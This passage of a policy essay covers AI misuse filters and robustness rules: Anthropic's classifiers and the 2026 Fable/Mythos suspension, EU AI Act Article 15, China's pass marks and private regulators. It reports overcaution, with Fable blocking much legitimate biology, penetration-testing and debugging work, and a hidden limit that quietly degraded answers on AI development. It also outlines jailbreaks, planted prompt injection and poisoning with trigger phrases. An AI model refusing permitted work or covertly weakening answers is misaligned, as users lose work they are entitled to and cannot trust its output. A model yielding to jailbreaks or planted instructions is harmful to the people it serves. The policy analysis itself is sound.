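If the 2025 design adds about 24% to the cost of running a model, the last one adds about 1%. It flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The evidence on robustness is thinner. The 8.8 in the second row rests on only two jailbreaks, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four if the two filters were equally good. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that made the final system answer all eight forbidden questions as fully as an unfiltered model would. But experts outside the reward programme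 found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### A policy that made release conditional

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set danger thresholds for future models, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, and committed the company to have stronger safeguards ready before releasing a model that crossed one. Sharma and colleagues state in a footnote that they did their work under this policy.

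Bloomberg Businessweek reports that in mid-February 2025 senior safety staff warned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that without the right safeguards, a model days from release could help people create bioweapons. Anthropic released that model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, later the same month under its ordinary safeguards. In May it launched Claude Opus 4 with the filter switched on, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI took a similar step under its own policy in July 2025, when it released an agent it classed as highly capable in biology.

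A firm's policy of releasing its strongest models only with misuse safeguards works like a ban on selling them unprotected, except that the firm imposes it on itself and can lift it at any time. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to hold back whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

### What California and the EU ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made such policies mandatory for the largest developers. They must publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which safeguards they apply and how they check that the safeguards work. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must follow their framework, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

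SB 53 is only as strict as the framework each company writes, because it doesn't require a filter or set any level of resistance to jailbreaks. A company that can be fined for breaking its promises also has a reason to promise less. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Anthropic for writing a separate framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping its own policy.

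The written requirements in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, go further. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the code to show that it meets the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Signatories commit to safeguards robust enough to withstand deliberate attacks such as jailbreaking. Each signatory must also set its own limit on acceptable risk and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. The code sets no maximum attack success rate.

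### One model, two products

By 2026 Anthropic was worried about hacking as well as weapons, because its newest model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In June it released the model in two versions, described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 was for everyone and had filters for cybersecurity, among other subjects. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards lifted and was for a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers. The November models keep this arrangement. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

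When the filter blocks a request to Fable, an older Claude model answers it. A user whose request is wrongly blocked therefore gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, which makes a strict filter easier for customers to accept. Anthropic made this filter very strict, deliberately blocking many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past it reaches only harmless material.

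At launch the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The exact rate was probably higher than the 0.05% of traffic that the weapons filter flagged in Cunningham and colleagues' study. Few innocent conversations resemble a request for nerve gas, but programmers checking their own code for flaws ask much the same questions as criminals checking someone else's.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

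Three days after the launch, on 12 June, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the government's reversal. The government restored selected users' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

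Officials cited national security in their letter but gave no specific concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces this to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. DW also links the order to potential weaknesses that could allow misuse.

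A jailbreak was therefore the likely trigger, but it doesn't explain the form of the order. The order also covered Mythos 5, which was sold without some of Fable's safeguards, so a hole in Fable's filter was not new evidence about Mythos. Americans could have used the jailbreak as easily as foreigners. Other companies' models stayed on sale, although Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

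Some observers suspected the order was political. The think tank R Street recounts that in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Just Security notes speculation that this dispute explains why the government singled out Anthropic. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls the order standardless and blames "contested technical facts and personality conflicts". Nobody has shown why officials acted, and the letters that ended the controls don't settle the question. Tech Policy Press quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for trusted partners to use Mythos. DW reports that the government lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

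The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier within about two weeks. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though that figure doesn't cover attacks adapted to the new classifier. The classifier also flags more innocent requests during routine programming. Anthropic reports that the government's testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the change. If so, the government took two models off the market for more than two weeks to close a small gap.

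### Refused work and unfiltered rivals

Even before the order, many users had complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad. In a later post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable blocks clearly criminal uses, such as writing ransomware, and penetration testing, in which a firm hires specialists to attack its own systems. It also blocks a large fraction of a third group that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Debugging and similar work should get through, though the filter sometimes blocks it. The safeguards hinder penetration testers most, because the filter evaluates the request and cannot verify whether the person asking has permission.

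Biologists are in a similar position. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, although in early testing it blocked about 55% fewer requests overall than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the newer filter is just as robust, which is plausible given how far Cunningham and colleagues cut false alarms. But the company also had a commercial reason to loosen the filter, and the number of blocked requests isn't enough to tell whether the filter became more accurate or just looser.

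Anthropic lost more goodwill over a limit that users couldn't see. At launch, Fable detected requests for help with developing advanced language models and gave less effective answers to them. Fortune (2026) reports that open-source researchers and AI safety experts objected, and that Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and made the limit visible. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted this whole category of refusals removed. Such a limit also hampers Anthropic's competitors, which makes it harder to accept as purely a safety measure.

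A filter on one company's model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks reflects this. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates zero whatever its other scores. The Amazon technique would presumably rate zero. Anthropic has an interest in that result, since the government had punished it for the technique just before it drafted the scale.

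The reasoning is sound for any single jailbreak, since a leak of widely available knowledge does little harm. But if the whole industry applies it, the least careful developer sets the standard. Each time a rival ships a strong model with a weak filter, or publishes weights that anyone can run without one, the same failure in a careful company's filter is rated less severe. Developers also have no agreed way to compare filters, so a customer or regulator can't easily tell which ones are weak.

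### Why Anthropic paid for a filter

Fear of regulation is a good explanation for the June patch but a poor one for the original filter. Anthropic was using the filter by May 2025, before the EU published its code or California passed SB 53. Companies could already expect rules, since in 2024 the EU had adopted the AI Act and California's legislature had passed a tougher bill, which the governor vetoed. But a company that mainly feared regulation would be unlikely to ask for more, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants mandatory testing for cyber and biological risks. A less flattering reading is that a firm with strong filters loses little from a law that forces its rivals to build them.

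Commercial need is easier to document. Anthropic states that Fable's safeguards allow it to offer the model to all users, and that it tuned them conservatively in June to release the model "both safely and quickly". A filter turned a product for a few vetted partners into one for the mass market, which also explains the effort to reduce the filter's cost and false alarms. Commercial need doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't sell the unfiltered model to everyone. No law explicitly forbade it. The obstacle was the company's own judgement of the danger, or its fear of blame if a customer used the model in an attack.

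Concern about harm fits the order of events best. Anthropic published its policy before the EU adopted the AI Act, and it was using the filter before SB 53 or the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. The strongest evidence is that Anthropic held back its own models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's statement that Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which had not met the standard he thought more capable models needed. This pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which was meant to improve security and alignment.

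Caution can benefit a company, however. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but investors evidently didn't see the delays as a disaster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a benefit in hiring. Some recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and when they tell this to the companies they turned down, those companies become more interested in the practice.

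Nolan also reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Their main complaint is that Anthropic uses its models to build stronger ones, which no misuse filter addresses. The pause also leaves Fable 5.2 on the market, so Anthropic gives up only the revenue from models it has yet to launch.

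## Robustness as a legal requirement: the EU AI Act and China's pass marks

Anthropic wrote its own conditions for releasing a model and could rewrite them, but a company can't rewrite a law. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes robustness a condition for selling certain AI systems in Europe. The robustness rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they don't state how robust a product has to be. China already uses numerical pass marks for chatbots, but meeting them is much easier than resisting an attacker.

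### What Article 15 covers

Article 15 of the act contains the robustness rules, which apply only to "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its purpose rather than the power of its model. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, marks exams, scores people for credit or helps a robot perform surgery. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must comply with the rules.

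Most of the products in the earlier cases fall outside Article 15. A general chatbot and an agent that orders printer paper aren't high-risk uses. Grok's image editor comes under the new prohibition instead. Software that searches a crowd for a face is high-risk, but software that verifies a bank customer's identity is not. The act leaves AI in cars to the EU's vehicle-safety laws, which should adopt similar requirements later.

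Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. The provider chooses the accuracy measures and must state the results in the instructions for use, along with the level of robustness and security the buyer should expect. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself or its surroundings, for example by having a backup. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must deal with feedback loops, in which a model's own decisions distort the data it learns from next.

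The cybersecurity part is unusual for a product law because it names attacks on machine learning.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example with CV-sorting software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data poisoning | Tampers with the training data | Adds false hiring records so that the model favours one university |
| Model poisoning | Tampers with a ready-made component used in training | Publishes a free language model that rates any CV containing a certain phrase highly |
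| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Designs an input that makes the model err | Hides an instruction in a CV |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extracts information about the model or its training data | Sends in many CVs to work out what earlier applicants wrote |

Article 15 adds "model flaws" to this list. Nolte and colleagues point out that researchers don't use this term, so a provider can't be sure what it covers. The list doesn't name prompt injection, but it isn't exhaustive, and the CV with hidden text that David C describes is clearly an input designed to cause a model to make a mistake.

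### Why "appropriate" is hard to test

Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and deliberate attacks, but the AI Act uses it only for accidents and calls resistance to attacks "cybersecurity". The act gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models a cybersecurity duty, which covers jailbreaks and is set out in detail in the EU's code of practice. Nolte and colleagues found no matching duty for robustness, so nothing in the act requires those developers to deal with distribution shift.

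The required level is also unclear. The article first requires an "appropriate" level and then, for accidents, that systems be "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues read the second phrase as explaining the first. For attacks, systems need only be "resilient", with safeguards that suit the circumstances and the risks. Nolte and colleagues think this standard is slightly lower, perhaps because a provider has less control over attackers than over its own mistakes. Both levels depend on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the act allows some risk to remain. Two competent testers could therefore disagree about whether the same product complies. American car standards avoid this problem because the law requires them to be objective.

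A provider can also make a product look robust by choosing a favourable measure. Suppose a hospital's software checks 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a tumour. With the old scanner, it finds 45 of the tumours and wrongly flags 20 healthy patients, for an overall accuracy of 97.5%. With a new scanner, it finds only 30 tumours and wrongly flags 10 healthy patients, for an accuracy of 97%. Overall accuracy has barely changed, but the software now misses 40% of tumours instead of 10%. Nolte and colleagues warn of this kind of "robustness hacking" and want standards to tell providers which measures to use.

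Another difficulty is that the law applies to whole systems, while most research tests models. CV-screening software, for example, might remove invisible text before its model reads the page, so the system could pass even though the model would follow a hidden instruction. Nolte and colleagues think a provider must assess each component separately and combine the results, but there is no agreed way to combine them. The act also does not define "consistent" performance. Some variation is unavoidable, and a developer that replaces its model every few months will have trouble showing that the product behaves as it did when it was approved.

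### From a legal phrase to a checklist

EU product laws usually leave such details to harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, and a committee of experts drafts it. National standards bodies then collect public comments on the draft. The Commission checks the finished standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. A product that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

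Because of the presumption, a maker of CV software that follows a standard can show that it completed each step, instead of having to justify its own idea of "appropriate". The steps might include listing everyone who can send text to the system, testing it with hidden instructions, recording how many worked and fixing the causes. An authority could still find that the product breaks the law, but it would have to explain why following the standard was not enough.

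Following a standard is voluntary, but providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so the standard may be the only detailed test anyone applies before sale. Providers of face recognition and other biometric systems can avoid an assessment by an independent body if they apply harmonised standards in full. Breaking the high-risk rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

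The European Commission asked for separate specifications on robustness and cybersecurity, according to its *General FAQ*. A single numerical limit is difficult to set because the same standard has to cover exam marking and surgery, and a 5% attack success rate might be tolerable in exam marking but unacceptable in surgery. The committee can instead require each provider to set and justify its own limit, but then the limit will be only as strict as the provider chooses.

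### Which standards exist

| Standard | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EN 18286 | A provider's quality management | Harmonised in October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Draft |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness, in the version put out for comment | Draft |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Assessing the robustness of neural networks | Published, but not harmonised |

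According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a company that follows the only harmonised standard is presumed to conform with Article 17 of the EU AI Act, on quality management. The standard covers how a company organises its work, so following it creates no presumption that a product resists attacks.

The cybersecurity draft comes closest to an attack test. Its abstract in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), published by the German standards body DIN, lists the attacks named in Article 15 and promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a safeguard achieves its goal. Such criteria would help a provider even if they set no maximum attack success rate.

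The robustness draft has a less certain future. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), the Serbian standards institute's entry for it, describes "high-level horizontal requirements" on accuracy and robustness and lists a comment period ending 6 January 2026. But Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July overview from Luxembourg, lists transparency as the subject of part 2 of the same series and shows no separate part on robustness. The committee may have rearranged the series after the comments.

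### Why the standards were late

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed that date and a second one in August 2025. The experts had started before legislators finished the act and were trying to standardise tests that researchers still disagreed about. Public comment on the cybersecurity draft began only on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026). That was less than three months before the rules were due to apply.

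The standards bodies have taken shortcuts to catch up. National members normally vote on a standard after the public comments. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a draft with enough support at the comment stage could skip this vote, and that the committee would deal with the comments in the next edition. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports strict time limits for resolving comments. The cybersecurity standard may therefore omit an attack even if an expert notices that it is missing from the draft, and providers who follow the standard would still get the presumption of conformity.

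Who writes the standards also matters. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of the AI committee and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, but they also have to pay to meet the standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, asks the Commission to make the drafting more open.

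### The postponement

In July 2026 the European Union delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, giving late standards as one reason. Stand-alone systems, such as software that screens CVs, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, a year longer. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

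*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, sets out the arguments for and against the delay. The Commission argued that companies faced a heavier burden than expected because standards, guidance and national authorities were missing. It estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Industry groups agreed, and telecoms companies wanted the rules to apply only from a year after the standards were ready. Consumer and civil rights groups objected to the delay and to weakening digital protections. The Commission had not assessed the proposal's likely effects because it considered the changes technical.

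The Commission's point about missing standards is strong for tests that specialists still dispute, but weaker for obvious ones. A company can hide an instruction in a CV and see how its software responds without waiting for a standard. The Commission also didn't measure the harm to people whom fragile systems wrongly reject during the delay, so its savings estimate doesn't show whether the delay is worth it.

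The Commission originally proposed that the rules start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, and no later than the present dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. This was probably an improvement, because under the first plan the companies on the drafting committee could have delayed the rules by working slowly. The companies may still hope that legislators will postpone the dates again.

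A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies of it. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then leave the design alone. If a stronger defence counted as a significant change, adding it would bring the whole system under the rules. Frequent model updates may end the exemption for many products, but cheap products that are rarely updated could keep it for years.

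### Did firms prepare early?

There is little evidence that companies made their products more robust in anticipation of Article 15. A 2024 Deloitte survey of 500 managers in Germany found that nearly half of the companies had not yet seriously started on the AI Act. The Commission says the burden was heavier than expected, so some of the others did spend money, but it may have gone to lawyers and documentation. No one seems to have publicly tested high-risk products both before and after the act.

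The Commission didn't anticipate expensive technical work in its early estimates either. Niestadt reports that the Commission first put the maximum cost of compliance at €10,000 per company and later accepted that some costs could be higher. With €10,000, a company could pay for a risk assessment and some tests, but rarely for robust training at the prices Raff and colleagues estimate.

Waiting also made sense for companies that only wanted to comply. Early work might not have matched the final standard, and companies that met the original date had already taken on costs that the postponement let their rivals put off. Vendors of face checks, by contrast, began buying injection tests ahead of a European deadline once CEN had published a method.

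### China's pass marks

Chinese regulators set requirements for generative AI before there was agreement on how to measure robustness. Under interim rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which sets numerical pass marks for the assessment.

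| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers covering 31 kinds of risk | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The document had no direct legal force. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and is officially voluntary, as the "T" in its name indicates. But registration is compulsory, and officials judge applications with these requirements in mind, so a company that ignored them would risk being unable to launch. The *Financial Times*, in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou whose model at first failed the officials' own tests for unclear reasons and took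 months to pass.

Setting limits in both directions is a good idea, because a chatbot that refused everything would fail the third test. The EU has no requirements this concrete for chatbots.

However, the refusal test mainly covers content the government doesn't want people to read. The questions cover 17 of the 31 risks, which include undermining the socialist system, harming the country's image, promoting terrorism, pornography and discrimination. Companies appear to have responded to the test. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu found that Chinese models declined political questions about China much more often than foreign models did. Chinese companies had other reasons to censor, including older laws on online content, so the pass marks don't fully explain the difference.

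### What a fixed test misses

The company builds its own question banks, within quotas for each kind of risk, and must update them regularly. It can therefore train its model on questions very similar to those in the test. Even if it doesn't, a random sample measures how the service handles typical forbidden questions, but an attacker can keep rewording one until the service answers it.

The 2024 document includes one measure against persistent users. A provider should suspend the service for anyone who enters illegal content three times in a row or five times in a day. This makes a long search for a successful prompt much harder, although if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a user would still have a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The limit covers only attempts that the provider's filters recognise and applies only to the provider's own service.

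Outside tests of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, produced figures very different from the pass marks. In Cisco's *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (Kassianik and Karbasi, 2025), DeepSeek R1 complied with all 50 harmful requests when tested with an automated jailbreaking method. Later that year, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

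These results don't show that DeepSeek's public service fell short of the Chinese pass marks. The pass marks apply to the whole service, but NIST's evaluators ran the downloaded model on their own machines, without the filters around DeepSeek's chatbot. DeepSeek's own account of R1, published in *Nature* in 2025, rated the bare model's safety as moderate and the filtered version's as better. The testers also had their own interests, since Cisco sells AI security and NIST is part of a government that competes with China.

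Weak resistance to jailbreaks wasn't limited to Chinese models. In the Cisco test, Meta's Llama 3.1 complied with 96% of the requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o with 86% and OpenAI's o1-preview with 26%. The American developers had no legal pass mark to meet, and some did much better than DeepSeek. A rule that a company can satisfy with prepared questions gives it no reason to build defences like o1-preview's.

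| Rule | Number to meet | Attackers in the test | Applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | None | The law names attacks, but no harmonised test exists | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| China's refusal test | At least 95% refused, and no more than 5% of harmless questions | None required | Already, through registration |
| NIST's rule on fake faces | Fewer than 7% of impostors get through | Laboratories make their own fakes | Already, for US federal agencies' suppliers |

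### Competing private regulators

Testing against adaptive attackers requires people who keep inventing attacks, and governments find it hard to hire enough of them. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, proposed paying private firms to do this testing. Their worked example is adversarial attacks on commercial drones.

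Under their plan, the government sets a target, such as a limit on how often attackers can make a drone misread its surroundings. It then licenses private regulators that can show their methods meet the target. Every drone company must by law hire one of these regulators but may choose which. One regulator might require adversarial training, while another might let companies add a second sensor and then hire hackers to attack the drone. The regulators compete on price and on how little they burden companies. The government checks whether each regulator's clients meet the target and can withdraw its licence if they don't.

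If regulators competed for customers, their methods could change without a new law or a new edition of a standard. A regulator that found a cheaper way to make drones robust would win customers, so it would have a financial reason to improve its tests. Under the EU's system, by contrast, a company that follows an outdated harmonised standard keeps its presumption of conformity until the Commission withdraws the reference to that standard.

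One objection is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities and could switch agencies, and the agencies gave top grades to many securities that later failed. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government's power over licences to prevent this. That power is useful only if officials can measure the results independently. This is feasible for drones, because people can see them crash, but a chatbot that has helped someone plan an attack leaves no such evidence before the attack.

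Paying regulators for results can also go wrong. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled such a market mathematically in *Both Eyes Open*. In their model, if the government rewards regulators only for catching unsafe companies, companies learn to behave just well enough for the amount of checking they expect, and regulators lose their reason to develop better methods. They recommend always paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. This scheme, too, requires the government to have some way of discovering what the regulators missed.

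A regulator for the most capable models would have only a handful of possible clients. Losing one could ruin the regulator, so it would be reluctant to fail any of them.

Europe already gives private firms some of this authority. Manufacturers choose and pay the independent bodies that certify many medical devices. One such body, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The inspectors announced their visits in advance, so PIP could hide the material. The fraud came to light in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. The inspectors had examined the company's account of how it worked. Testing implants bought from a hospital could have exposed the fraud.

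Spoof detection may be the easiest place to try Clark and Hadfield's idea. NIST has set a maximum failure rate, and commercial laboratories already compete for the testing work. Officials would still need to buy certified products, attack them with new fakes, and withdraw approval from any laboratory whose certificates were repeatedly wrong.
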